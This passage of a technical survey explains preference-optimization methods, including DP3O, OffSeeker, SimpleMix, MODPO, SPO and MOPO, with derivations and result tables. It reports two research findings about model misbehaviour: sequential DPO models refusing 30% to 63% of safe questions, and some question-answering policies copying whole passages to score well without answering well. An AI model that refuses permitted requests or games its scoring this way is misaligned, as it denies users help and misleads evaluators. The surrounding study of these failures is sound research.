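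$$-\big[q\log\sigma(m_\theta)+(1-q)\log\sigma(-m_\theta)\big], \qquad q=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\hat p$$

Setting $\alpha=1$ gives DPO. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\hat p=0.7$, the soft label $q$ is 0.85 and the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.73, whereas DPO would keep widening the margin. If the reward model gives $\hat p=0.2$, which suggests a labelling mistake, the target margin falls to 0.41. With the same $\hat p$ and $\alpha=0$, the target would be −1.39, which reverses the original label.

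The method depends on the reward model judging better than the policy's own implicit reward, although both learn from the same pairs. To see why it might, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model and a DPO policy on randomly assigned labels, starting both from the same 1.4-billion-parameter model. After three passes, DPO had memorised the labels almost perfectly, while the reward model's loss stayed at the level of guessing. They attribute this to the output layer, which has about 2,000 parameters in the reward model and 103 million in the language model. This difference cannot be the whole explanation if training also updates the layers beneath, but the result fits Swamy and colleagues' view that a reward model tends to find simple rules.

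The main comparison uses a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on 4,700 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A larger "gold" reward model supplied the original labels and evaluated the results. The iterative runs had three rounds, each using a third of the prompts and eight samples per prompt. The table shows the average of the win rates against the SFT model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

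| Source of responses | No separate reward model | Reward model, hard labels | Reward model, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored pairs | 63.3% (DPO) | not reported | 68.0% (DP3O) |
| New responses each round | 66.8% | 72.7% (iterative DPO) | 74.3% |

In the lower left cell, the policy's implicit reward labelled the new responses. Adding the reward model and soft labels gained 4.7 points on stored pairs and 7.5 on new ones. Using new responses instead of stored pairs gained 3.5 points without a reward model and 6.3 with one. Both changes help, but DP3O can provide only one of them.

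DP3O achieves half of iterative DPO's gain over offline DPO in win rate and about a third of its gain in gold reward, so Zhang and colleagues are generous in calling the two methods comparable. DPO took 0.92 hours, DP3O 1.55 and iterative DPO 2.67, so DP3O needed about a third of the extra time that iterative DPO did. The iterative run took 2.9 times as long as DPO, close to the factor of three in the budget above, though the hours include overheads that the budget leaves out. Iterative DPO was behind offline DPO after one round and still slightly behind after two, so a team that could run only two rounds of this kind would have done better offline.

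Noisy labels strengthen the case for staying offline. With 30% of the labels flipped, DP3O scored 59.6%, iterative DPO 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the offline methods fell to between 37% and 40%, but iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and won only 17% of its comparisons with the model it started from. A reward model trained on such noisy labels learns little about the true preferences, and iterative DPO trains the policy on that model's predictions as though they were certain.

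The gains over DPO were smaller on larger models. DP3O raised length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores from 15.1% to 17.6% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.3% for Llama-3-8B. Both models still did worse on GSM8K than before preference training, though the drop was smaller than with DPO.

### OffSeeker: research agents trained offline

If Swamy and colleagues are right, research agents should be hard to train offline, because they must plan a long series of web searches and page visits to answer a question. They are also expensive to train online, because every attempt uses paid search services.

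Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OffSeeker*, trained such an agent without online reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 33,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's reasoning, searches and results. Proprietary models had produced most of these using the live web. The fine-tuned model then attempted each new task several times, and a language-model judge scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per task and about 21,000 in total.

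The table compares the result with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Scores are the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt.

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, SFT only | OffSeeker with DPO | WebExplorer-8B, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 | 47.6 |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2 | 26.6 | 31.8 |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6 | 12.8 | 14.6 |
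| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 | 53.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Each agent leads on three benchmarks. OffSeeker also scores slightly higher than WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent trained online, on the Chinese version of BrowseComp (26.6 to 25.5). But these systems differ in their data as well as their training method, and most of OffSeeker's ability comes from supervised fine-tuning. DPO added between 1.0 and 3.9 points. The largest gain, on GAIA, amounts to four questions out of the 103 in the text-only version.

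Comparing each agent before and after its final training stage is more informative. In the scores that Zhou and colleagues collected, online training raised the 30-billion-parameter WebSailor-v2 from 28.3 to 44.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 66.0 to 74.1 on GAIA. It hardly changed the scores of DeepDive-9B, which went from 15.7 to 15.1 on the Chinese BrowseComp and from 5.6 to 6.3 on the English one. Online training can therefore raise scores far more than DPO raised OffSeeker's, but it doesn't always. A fair test would start both methods from the same fine-tuned model and train with each until it stopped bringing improvement.

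Zhou and colleagues ran GRPO on a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model for 50 steps, mainly to measure how much money and compute it required. The run used about $350 of search calls, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs, for a total of about 1,100 to 1,600 GPU-hours. Bursts of searches also risked hitting the rate limits of outside services.

OffSeeker's reported search cost of zero is accurate only once the data exists, because the SFT model had to search the web to produce the candidate trajectories. If each GRPO step covered 128 tasks with eight attempts each, an attempt cost about 0.7 cents. With at most four pairs per task and at least four attempts at each task, building 21,000 pairs would have taken at least 21,000 attempts and cost at least $140. That is still less than the GRPO run cost, and because the dataset is public, other teams can use it without paying for those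 searches again.

### The best source depends on the model and the task

Offline pairs can come from the model about to be trained or from other models, and researchers disagree about which is better. In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar and colleagues (2024) studied when on-policy sampling matters. According to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025), they used theory and experiments and found that methods with on-policy sampling generally do better in practice. Zhang, Zhou and Cai object that Tajwar and colleagues overlooked the quality of the reward model.

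Sun and colleagues tested whether the advantage holds for every model by training three models for two rounds, using either existing UltraFeedback responses or new responses from the current model in each round. The same preference model, PairRM, labelled all the responses. The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 scores. The two approximate values are calculated from the reported gains.

| Data in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B after SFT | Phi-2 |
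|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Existing | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| New | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Existing, then existing | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Existing, then new | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| New, then existing | 36.4% | about 22% | 5.7% |
| New, then new | 44.5% | about 19% | 5.6% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had preference training, improved more in every case when trained on its own responses. Zephyr did much better when trained on existing responses first and then on its own. Phi-2 never did better with its own responses, but all its scores are within about two points of each other, so they are weak evidence.

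Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer (preference injection), and then needs high-quality ones (preference fine-tuning). They also propose testing which stage a model has reached by checking whether the existing data or the model's own output is closer to the distribution of responses the annotator favours.

A simpler explanation is that a weak model rarely writes good answers, so its own pairs mostly compare one poor answer with another. Responses from better models provide the good answers it lacks. Once the model can write good answers itself, it learns less from offline pairs. Zephyr's results fit either account, and both imply that a weak SFT model should start with offline data, while a well-trained one can skip it.

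The task matters too. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) compared pairs written by the SFT model with pairs from a pool of other models. It calls the first source on-policy, but both datasets were complete before training began, so every run was offline. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training on the model's own responses scored 5.7 points higher on maths prompts and 7.0 points higher on coding prompts. Training on other models' responses scored 2.9 points higher on creative writing and 3.3 points higher on personal recommendations. These figures come from small categories within AlpacaEval, so the differences on open-ended tasks are only suggestive.

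SimpleMix draws from both sources with equal probability and runs ordinary DPO. The table shows each method's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate after training on the same number of UltraFeedback pairs.

| Method | Tülu-3-8B after SFT | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models' responses | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The SFT model's responses | 15.2% | 27.3% |
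| HyPO | 18.1% | 27.9% |
| Shi and colleagues' mixed sampler | 17.3% | 27.8% |
| SimpleMix | 20.6% | 29.4% |

SimpleMix also performed best on a second dataset, HelpSteer2, with both models. The gain is large for the weaker starting model and modest for the stronger one. SimpleMix is an attractive default because it beats HyPO and the mixed sampler with data mixed only once, while both of those methods need fresh samples during training.

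The two studies found different gains from training a strong model on its own responses. In Sun and colleagues' study, Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from existing pairs, while in Li and Khashabi's, Llama-3.1 gained slightly less from its own responses than from existing pairs. The studies used different model versions and annotators, and either could explain the discrepancy.

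### What published recipes do

Offline DPO is still a standard stage in training open models, especially those built for languages other than English. *Jais 2* (2026) describes Arabic-centred models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, trained on more than 200,000 preference pairs. The developers rewrote prompts from public collections and had their own model answer them. A frontier language model then criticised each answer and supplied a preferred one. The developers call this self-play, but it is closer to DNO's use of a teacher, without the repeated rounds. They chose $\beta=0.1$ after a search over settings, and they credit DPO with better instruction-following in both Arabic and English.

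Other teams reuse public pairs and add a little data of their own. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026), which describes a family of Hebrew models, reports sampling 150,000 English pairs from the public Tülu 3 mixture and adding on-policy examples. The developers also added a few thousand pairs to correct specific faults, such as answering in the wrong language after using a tool. They made some of these pairs by telling the model which language to use and then deleting that instruction from the stored pair. They mostly left their reasoning models out of DPO because too few other models shared the same reasoning format to provide varied comparisons. Off-policy data is therefore less useful when a model's output format is new.

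Fixed pairs can also introduce faults. *Fanar* (2025), which describes another Arabic-centred model, traces a tendency to default to one language to an imbalance between Arabic and English pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate preference dataset for each of two model sizes, which makes sense when the pairs depend on a particular model's errors. *ALLaM* (2024) chose DPO over PPO for purely practical reasons: its computing set-up and a lack of time.

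Olmo 3 built its pairs by taking the chosen response from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model. This guarantees a contrast in quality without anyone judging each pair, although neither response comes from the policy being trained. Olmo 3 then moved to online reinforcement learning with a GRPO-family method. Many research agents are trained in the same order. Of the eight systems that Zhou and colleagues list alongside OffSeeker, six train offline first and then online, one trains only online and one only offline. In such recipes, DPO or supervised fine-tuning comes first and takes less compute, and the online stage concentrates on tasks whose answers a program or judge can check. *Jais 2* names both GRPO and DPO in its overview, but its account of preference training covers only DPO.

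It is harder to tell how much the leading closed models rely on offline data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish their preference data, and they generally don't disclose how many rounds they run, how often they refresh the responses or whether they use DPO at all. The open recipes mostly come from teams with far less computing power, so the compute saved by offline training matters more to them.

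## Putting several objectives into the loss

A single label per pair doesn't show how the annotator weighed one standard against another, so some datasets have a separate label for each standard. BeaverTails, a public collection of responses to prompts that invite harmful answers, has one label for which response in a pair is more helpful and another for which is more harmless. A detailed answer to a dangerous request can easily be labeled more helpful but less harmless than the other response.

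When each objective has its own labels, whoever trains the model decides how to balance the objectives and can change that balance without relabelling the data. This requires a loss that combines the objectives.

### Pareto fronts and weighted sums

Suppose four policies have helpfulness and safety scores of (9, 2), (7, 6), (6, 5) and (3, 9). The third is worse than the second on both objectives, so there is no reason to use it. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of policies for which improving one objective means worsening another.

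The usual way to pick a point on the front is scalarisation, which turns several rewards into one number. Given a weight vector $w$, whose entries sum to one, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\Big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In the example, equal weights select the policy with scores (7, 6), while a safety weight of 0.9 selects the one with scores (3, 9). Multi-objective RLHF trains a reward model for each objective, then runs reinforcement learning once per weight vector to produce a set of policies along the Pareto front.

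Objectives with equal weights can still have unequal influence, because Bradley–Terry rewards are measured in log-odds and their size depends on how consistent the annotators are. If annotators agree 95% of the time about which response is safer but only 70% of the time about which is more helpful, the reward gaps are 2.94 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. With equal weights, safety then has about 3.5 times as much influence as helpfulness.

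### Deriving MODPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, showed how to optimise a weighted reward without reinforcement learning. (They are not the group behind OffSeeker.) Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), starts from the same closed-form policy as DPO, with the weighted reward in place of the single one:

$$\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y) = \beta\left[\log Z(x) + \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

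Nobody has labelled pairs by the weighted reward, so this equation cannot go straight into the Bradley–Terry model. But labels do exist for some single objective $k$. Solving for that objective's reward gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\,r_i(x,y)\right]$$

This can go into the Bradley–Terry model for objective $k$'s labels, and the subtraction removes $\log Z(x)$ as before. Write $m_\theta$ for the policy's implicit reward for the chosen response minus that for the rejected one, and $\Delta r_i$ for the same difference in reward $i$. The loss is

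$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_k}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{1}{w_k}\Big(m_\theta - \sum_{i\neq k} w_i\,\Delta r_i\Big)\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}_k$ contains the pairs labelled for objective $k$. This is the DPO loss with two changes. The coefficient $\beta$ becomes $\beta/w_k$, and the other objectives' rewards supply a margin. With all the weight on objective $k$, it reduces to ordinary DPO. In code, it takes two more lines.

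Training goes as follows:

1. Train a reward model for every objective except $k$, or reuse public ones.
2. Choose a weight vector.
3. Train a policy on objective $k$'s pairs with the MODPO loss, using the SFT model as the reference.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each further trade-off.

The reward models from step 1 are reused for every weight vector. In the safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues trained a model with DPO on harmlessness alone and used its implicit reward. They also used that model as the policy for the weight vector that puts all the weight on harmlessness, where the MODPO loss is undefined because $w_k$ is zero.

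The method also works without preference labels. If the labels on $\mathcal{D}_k$ are random, objective $k$ has no reward gaps, so the loss is lowest when the policy's margin equals the weighted gap in the other rewards. Zhou and colleagues used random labels in this way to train on three automatic scores at once.

### A pair with conflicting labels

Suppose response A is more helpful than response B by a reward gap of 1, but less safe by a gap of 2. Annotators then prefer A in 73% of helpfulness comparisons and 12% of safety comparisons. With equal weights, the weighted gap is

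$$0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-2) = -0.5$$

so the policy should favour B. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies B's odds over A by $e^{5}$, or about 148.

MODPO reaches this target by training on the helpfulness labels. Its loss is lowest when the term inside the sigmoid equals the true helpfulness gap, so $(m+1)/0.5 = 1$ and $m=-0.5$, where $m$ is the policy's margin for A over B. Training on the safety labels, with helpfulness as the margin, gives the same value of $m$.

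The correction also appears in the first gradient step. The margin term changes the sigmoid weight from the usual 0.50 to 0.12 when the helpfulness label favours A, and to 0.88 when it favours B. The average update therefore moves the policy toward B, even though A wins 73% of these labels.

A simpler approach is to compute a DPO loss for each set of labels and average the two. That average is lowest when the policy's modelled preference equals the average of the two label frequencies:

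$$\sigma(m) = 0.5\times 0.731 + 0.5\times 0.119 = 0.425, \qquad m \approx -0.30$$

The policy still favours B, but it now multiplies B's odds by only about 20. Pooling the two datasets, or picking one of the two labels at random for each pair, has the same effect. All these methods average probabilities, whereas the weighted objective averages rewards. The sigmoid maps large reward gaps to nearly the same probability. In the table, the helpfulness gap stays at 1 while A becomes more dangerous. Negative values favour B.

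| Safety gap | Equal weights: weighted reward | Equal weights: averaged loss | 70% helpfulness: weighted reward | 70% helpfulness: averaged loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| −4 | −1.50 | −0.51 | −0.50 | +0.07 |
| −8 | −3.50 | −0.55 | −1.70 | +0.05 |

With a 70% weight on helpfulness, the averaged loss favours A however dangerous it is. The safety labels carry the other 30%, and they record which response is safer but not how harmful the other one is. This may be reasonable if the weights represent shares of a population with different tastes, but it is a poor way to weigh a slightly better answer against a serious harm.

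MODPO's advantage depends on knowing the size of the reward gap between the two responses in a pair. A single safety label does not give that size, so the margin has to come from a reward model trained on many other pairs. Any error in that model's estimate of the gap carries over into the policy's target, multiplied by the objective's weight.

### MODPO against multi-objective RLHF

Zhou and colleagues compared fronts on two tasks. For the safety task, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 BeaverTails pairs at six weight vectors. In the controlled version, two existing reward models labelled the pairs and scored the results in place of people. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF at both $\beta=0.1$ and $\beta=0.5$. MODPO did better towards the helpful end, while RLHF did slightly better towards the harmless end. Zhou and colleagues suggest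 that harmlessness suits reinforcement learning because a policy can easily discover the safe strategy of refusing to answer. At $\beta=0.5$, MODPO's lead was larger but came with a slightly higher KL divergence.

MODPO also beat the averaged DPO losses in both settings. This agrees with the worked pair, although Zhou and colleagues offer a different explanation, that learning from two noisy sets of labels at once may be harder than learning from one at a time. Both mechanisms could contribute. MODPO again produced a better front than RLHF with the real human labels, as judged by language models.

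The second task was answering questions from supplied Wikipedia passages. The objectives were overall human preference and a score for relevance, factual accuracy or completeness. MODPO outperformed RLHF at similar KL divergence in all three combinations, and in two later tests with three objectives. Some policies trained with little weight on overall preference learned to copy whole passages, which avoids factual errors and omissions without producing a good answer.

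MODPO and RLHF differ more clearly in compute than in quality. On safety, training one policy took 4.0 GPU-hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. On question answering, it took 9.4 and 34.0. Six safety policies would therefore take about 24 GPU-hours instead of 83. MODPO saves compute by training on stored responses, so it also has offline DPO's problems with coverage. The evaluation used no human judges, and the method assumes that people's priorities add up linearly.

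### One objective after another

Another option is to run DPO on helpfulness labels and then again on safety labels. This avoids training separate reward models and lets a team add an objective when new data arrives, but the second stage can undo what the model learned in the first.

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, add a term to protect earlier objectives. Their method, SPO, begins with ordinary DPO, which turns the SFT model $\pi_0$ into $\pi_1$. The second stage maximises the second reward while limiting the KL divergence from $\pi_1$ and requiring the first reward to stay above a threshold. The solution is

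$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_1\exp\left(\frac{\alpha\,r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second stage protects the first objective. The first stage has already expressed $r_1$ as an implicit reward, so the same substitution as in DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(m_2 - \alpha\,m_1)\big]$$

Here $m_1$ is the difference in $\beta\log(\pi_1/\pi_0)$ between the two responses, which stays fixed during training, and $m_2$ is their difference in $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_1)$, which training changes. The gradient weight rises when the two objectives agree on a pair, which makes $m_1$ positive, and falls when they conflict. With $\alpha=0.1$ and a first-stage gap of 10, an agreeing pair starts with a weight of 0.73 and a conflicting pair with 0.27. As in offline DPO, only the current policy has to be in memory.

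In theory, the protection should hardly be necessary. Substituting the formula for $\pi_1$ shows that SPO's final policy is

$$\pi_2 \;\propto\; \pi_0\exp\left(\frac{(1+\alpha)\,r_1 + r_2}{\beta}\right)$$

Plain sequential DPO is the case $\alpha=0$, where both rewards count equally and their order makes no difference. This case has the same optimum as an equally weighted sum at half the $\beta$. For the pair above, the final gap would be −1 in either order. With $\alpha=0.1$, SPO would make it −0.9 if helpfulness came first and −1.2 if safety did. With more stages, earlier objectives receive more weight. After four stages, the weights are 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0.

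Real training behaves very differently. Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 models on about 27,000 pairs with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained on helpfulness first, and sharpened the conflict between the two goals by adding refusals, which are harmless but unhelpful. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred SPO's answers to those of other methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts.

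| Opponent | 7B, helpfulness | 7B, harmlessness | 13B, helpfulness | 13B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential DPO | 81.5% | 41.9% | 81.5% | 57.5% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 47.9% | 63.3% | 47.2% | 76.1% |
| DPO on harmlessness only | 64.6% | 48.1% | 64.0% | 51.8% |
| DPO on mixed labels | 87.3% | 57.7% | 59.9% | 58.6% |
| Safe-RLHF | 77.7% | 58.1% | 82.8% | 53.1% |

SPO nearly matched each specialist on the specialist's own objective and beat it on the other. Safe-RLHF, which uses reinforcement learning with a separate model for each objective, did worse than SPO on both. The mixed-label baseline was weak by design because it labelled pairs of harmless responses at random, which discarded helpfulness labels that could have been used without making responses less safe.

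Over five passes of harmlessness training, sequential DPO refused between 30% and 63% of 200 safe questions, while SPO refused none. One likely cause is that a refusal is always ranked above a harmful answer in harmlessness comparisons. With labels this consistent, DPO has no natural stopping point, so the second stage can overwhelm the finite margins learned in the first. Sequential DPO may also have been an unusually poor baseline, because SPO beat it on helpfulness more often than SPO beat the model that had never trained on helpfulness.

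A test with artificial preferences shows that sequential DPO can forget earlier objectives even when they don't conflict with later ones. Each of four stages rewarded a different special token, and a response could contain all four. Sequential DPO's final model used the last token 99.7% of the time, but it used the first only 10.7% of the time and never used the third. SPO's model used all four in 50.3% of its responses. The difference was much smaller on HelpSteer2, which rates real responses on several qualities. SPO won 55% to 58% of comparisons on the first three qualities and 49% on the last.

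### Does the order matter?

The exact optimum of sequential DPO does not depend on the order of the objectives, but a policy that stops short of it tends to favour whatever it learned last. When Lou and colleagues used the original dataset without the added refusals, they trained on harmlessness first. SPO then beat sequential DPO 76.9% of the time on harmlessness prompts but only 53.1% on helpfulness prompts. This reversed the earlier pattern, and in both cases sequential DPO lost to SPO most often on the objective it learned first. The datasets also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of order.

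The order can also matter because the second stage starts from the model the first stage produced, and a model that mostly refuses is a bad starting point for learning to be helpful. Lou and colleagues put harmlessness last in the experiments with added refusals because training on refusals first could make the model's language less varied.

However, sequential training does not always cause forgetting. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) compares sequential DPO in four settings, including compatible objectives and a strong safety signal. During later training, some earlier preferences partly degraded, some stayed stable, and some improved. The outcome depended on how the objectives were related, how strong their signals were, and which came first, so a team training sequentially has reason to try both orders.

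### Floors instead of weights

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) presents MOPO, a method that maximises one primary objective while requiring each of the others to meet a set minimum. For example, a developer could ask for the most helpful model that wins at least 60% of its safety comparisons. This is easier than choosing a safety weight, because few people can say what a weight of 0.4 means for a model's behaviour.

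Like IPO, MOPO works with win rates instead of rewards. Let $p_k(x,y)$ be the chance that response $y$ beats a response from the dataset's source on objective $k$, with objective 1 as the primary one. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[p_1(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[p_k(x,y)]\ge b_k \;\text{ for } k\ge 2$$

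The standard solution gives each floor $b_k$ a multiplier $\lambda_k\ge 0$, which acts as a price for falling short. For fixed multipliers, the best policy is

$$\pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\Big[p_1(x,y)+\sum_{k\ge2}\lambda_k\,p_k(x,y)\Big]\right)$$

Each update then moves the multipliers by

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda_k + \eta\,(b_k - \bar p_k)\big)$$

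where $\bar p_k$ is the policy's estimated win rate and $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is below the floor and falls while it is above.

For responses A and B from the worked pair, suppose that the reference model and the opponent each produce A and B equally often, and that $\beta=0.1$. Without a floor on the safety win rate, the policy produces A 91% of the time and wins 34% of safety comparisons. A floor of 60% reduces the probability of A to 24%. The corresponding multiplier is 0.91, so the floor has the same effect as weighting safety 0.91 times as heavily as helpfulness.

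In full, MOPO repeats these steps on stored pairs:

1. Estimate each secondary win rate pessimistically, by reweighting the data against that objective within a limited KL divergence. This guards against estimates that look good only by chance.
2. Update the multipliers, and compute how much more likely each stored response should become.
3. Train the policy to imitate the stored responses, weighted by those ratios.
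4. At regular intervals, make a recent policy the new reference, and set each floor to a fixed fraction of that policy's own win rate.

Step 4 avoids a search for suitable floors but weakens the guarantee. If the fraction is 0.9 and the policy's win rate falls to the floor each time, four resets lower the floor to 66% of the original win rate. Anyone with a hard safety requirement would need to keep the floor fixed.

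### Synthetic and language-model tests of MOPO

Agnihotri and colleagues first tested MOPO on problems with known answers. In one of them, the input and output are numbers between 0 and 1, and two simple formulas define the rewards. MOPO came close to the true Pareto front, while DPO missed large parts of it whether it was trained on one objective's labels, on only the pairs where both objectives agreed, or on labels from a weighted reward. The last comparison is not quite fair, because one weight vector is meant to produce one point on the front. A fairer test would vary the weights, as MODPO does.

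In a smaller test with three possible responses, MOPO chose the response that was best on both objectives if one existed. When two responses were each best on a different objective, it gave them equal probability. It also lowered the probability of a response that never appeared in the data, whereas DPO can raise it.

For language models, public reward models scored the results on the same helpfulness and harmlessness data. The table gives normalised helpfulness and harmlessness scores, in that order, averaged over five runs. PARM guides generation with a reward model conditioned on the chosen weights.

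| Starting model | DPO on agreeing pairs | MODPO | PARM | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31, 0.30 | 0.32, 0.33 | 0.40, 0.42 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Zephyr-7B | 0.34, 0.38 | 0.35, 0.33 | 0.45, 0.48 | 0.53, 0.51 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.32, 0.30 | 0.41, 0.39 | 0.48, 0.47 | 0.45, 0.47 |

MOPO beat MODPO on both objectives with all three models. Standard deviations were as high as 0.05, so the lead is clear for Llama and Zephyr but less so for Mistral, on which PARM did slightly better. With humour added as a third objective on Zephyr, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM scored lower on helpfulness (0.31) and humour (0.17) but higher on harmlessness (0.23). RLHF on helpfulness alone scored 0.76 on that objective but below zero on the other two.

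These scores do not show that floors are better than weights. MOPO also refreshes its reference, which lets a policy move further from its starting point, and the scores do not account for KL divergence. MODPO with a refreshed reference would be a more informative baseline.

### What a weighted sum cannot reach

Agnihotri and colleagues argue that methods based on a single weighted reward cannot recover the whole Pareto front. A classic example has three options with scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). None is better than another on both objectives, so all three are on the front. But a weighted sum never selects the third, because if the weights sum to 1, it always scores 4 and one of the other two scores at least 5. Weighted sums miss options in this way wherever the front bends inwards.

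Randomising between options removes the dent. Choosing each of the first two options half the time gives average rewards of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. A language model can do this because it samples its responses. Average rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL penalty is convex, so among all possible policies, every best trade-off between the rewards and the penalty is optimal for some set of weights.

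In one of the synthetic problems, for example, an output $y$ for an input of 0 earns rewards of $y^2$ and $-\ln(1+y)$. If the second reward must be at least −0.405, a deterministic policy maximises the first by outputting $y=0.5$, which earns 0.25 and −0.405. A policy that outputs 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise also averages 0.25 on the first reward, but averages a higher −0.173 on the second. The dented front therefore applies only to policies that always give the same output.

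MOPO's solution also uses a weighted sum, but of win rates instead of rewards, with multipliers learned during training. It cannot reach trade-offs that a sweep over the weights of the same win rates would miss. Agnihotri and colleagues also prove that some earlier approaches fall short of the Pareto front, and they list MODPO among them. However, their proof concerns methods that merge the parameters of separately trained networks, and MODPO trains a new policy for each weight vector.

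Floors have a practical advantage where the front is nearly straight. Suppose the reference model gives only the first two options, equally often, and $\beta=0.1$. Changing the first objective's weight from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the first option's probability from 12% to 88%. Adjusting weights is therefore an awkward way to find an even split, whereas a floor of 5 on each objective specifies it directly.

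The dent can still matter if a model cannot randomise because it always outputs its most likely response, or if a real network cannot represent the ideal mixture. More basically, a good average may not be what anyone wants. A model that answers half its dangerous requests in full and refuses the rest may have the same average scores as one that always gives a careful partial answer, but most people would prefer the second. Neither weights nor floors on averages express that preference. The remedy is to score each response by a nonlinear rule, such as the lower of its scores on the two objectives. By that rule, the (4, 4) option scores 4 and the even mixture of the other two scores 0.

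## One model for many trade-offs

MODPO trains a new model for every weight vector. With weights in steps of 0.1, there are 11 weight vectors for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Each MODPO safety policy took four GPU-hours to train, so at that rate covering three objectives would take 264 GPU-hours and leave the developer with 66 models to store.

It is cheaper to train one model per objective and combine them afterwards. Rewarded Soups averages the models' parameters in proportion to the weights, while multi-objective decoding (MOD) averages their log-probabilities for each next token. If every model is the exact optimum for its own reward, with the same $\beta$ and reference, then

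$$\prod_i \pi_i(y|x)^{w_i} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i\,r_i(x,y)\right)$$

which is the ideal policy for the weighted reward. As in Nash-MD, mixing one token at a time only approximates this formula. MOD also has to run every model for each token it generates.

A weight-conditioned model takes the weight vector as an extra input. It is trained on many weight vectors, so a user can change the trade-off after training by changing the input. Getting one network to behave well at every setting is difficult.

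### Measuring a front with hypervolume

Comparing these methods means comparing their whole fronts, usually by hypervolume. For two objectives, hypervolume is the area between the front and a reference point that is worse than every policy on both. The three policies on the earlier front have scores of (9, 2), (7, 6) and (3, 9). With a reference point of (0, 0), the first covers a rectangle with an area of 18, the second adds 28 and the third adds 9, for a total of 55. The policy at (6, 5) adds nothing, because its rectangle lies inside the one for (7, 6).

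Hypervolume reflects the quality of the scores more reliably than the range of trade-offs available. A single policy at (7.5, 7.5) has a hypervolume of 56.25, higher than the three policies together, though it offers only one trade-off. Moving the reference point to (−10, −10) reverses the ranking, with 335 for the three policies and 306 for the single one.

Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produced which point, so a model that swapped the weights for helpfulness and safety would get the same score as one that applied them correctly. The average weighted reward can detect this error because it scores each response by the weights in the request.

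### Putting the weights into the model

The simplest way to supply the weights is to write them in the prompt. Lee, Cho and Park use prefixes such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" in *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026). According to their review, *Controllable Preference Optimization* (2024) instead states a desired level for each objective and fine-tunes the model to meet those levels. Levels, like MOPO's floors, are easier to interpret than weights. But every weight vector has a best policy, whereas some combinations of levels are impossible to meet, such as top marks for both detail and brevity.

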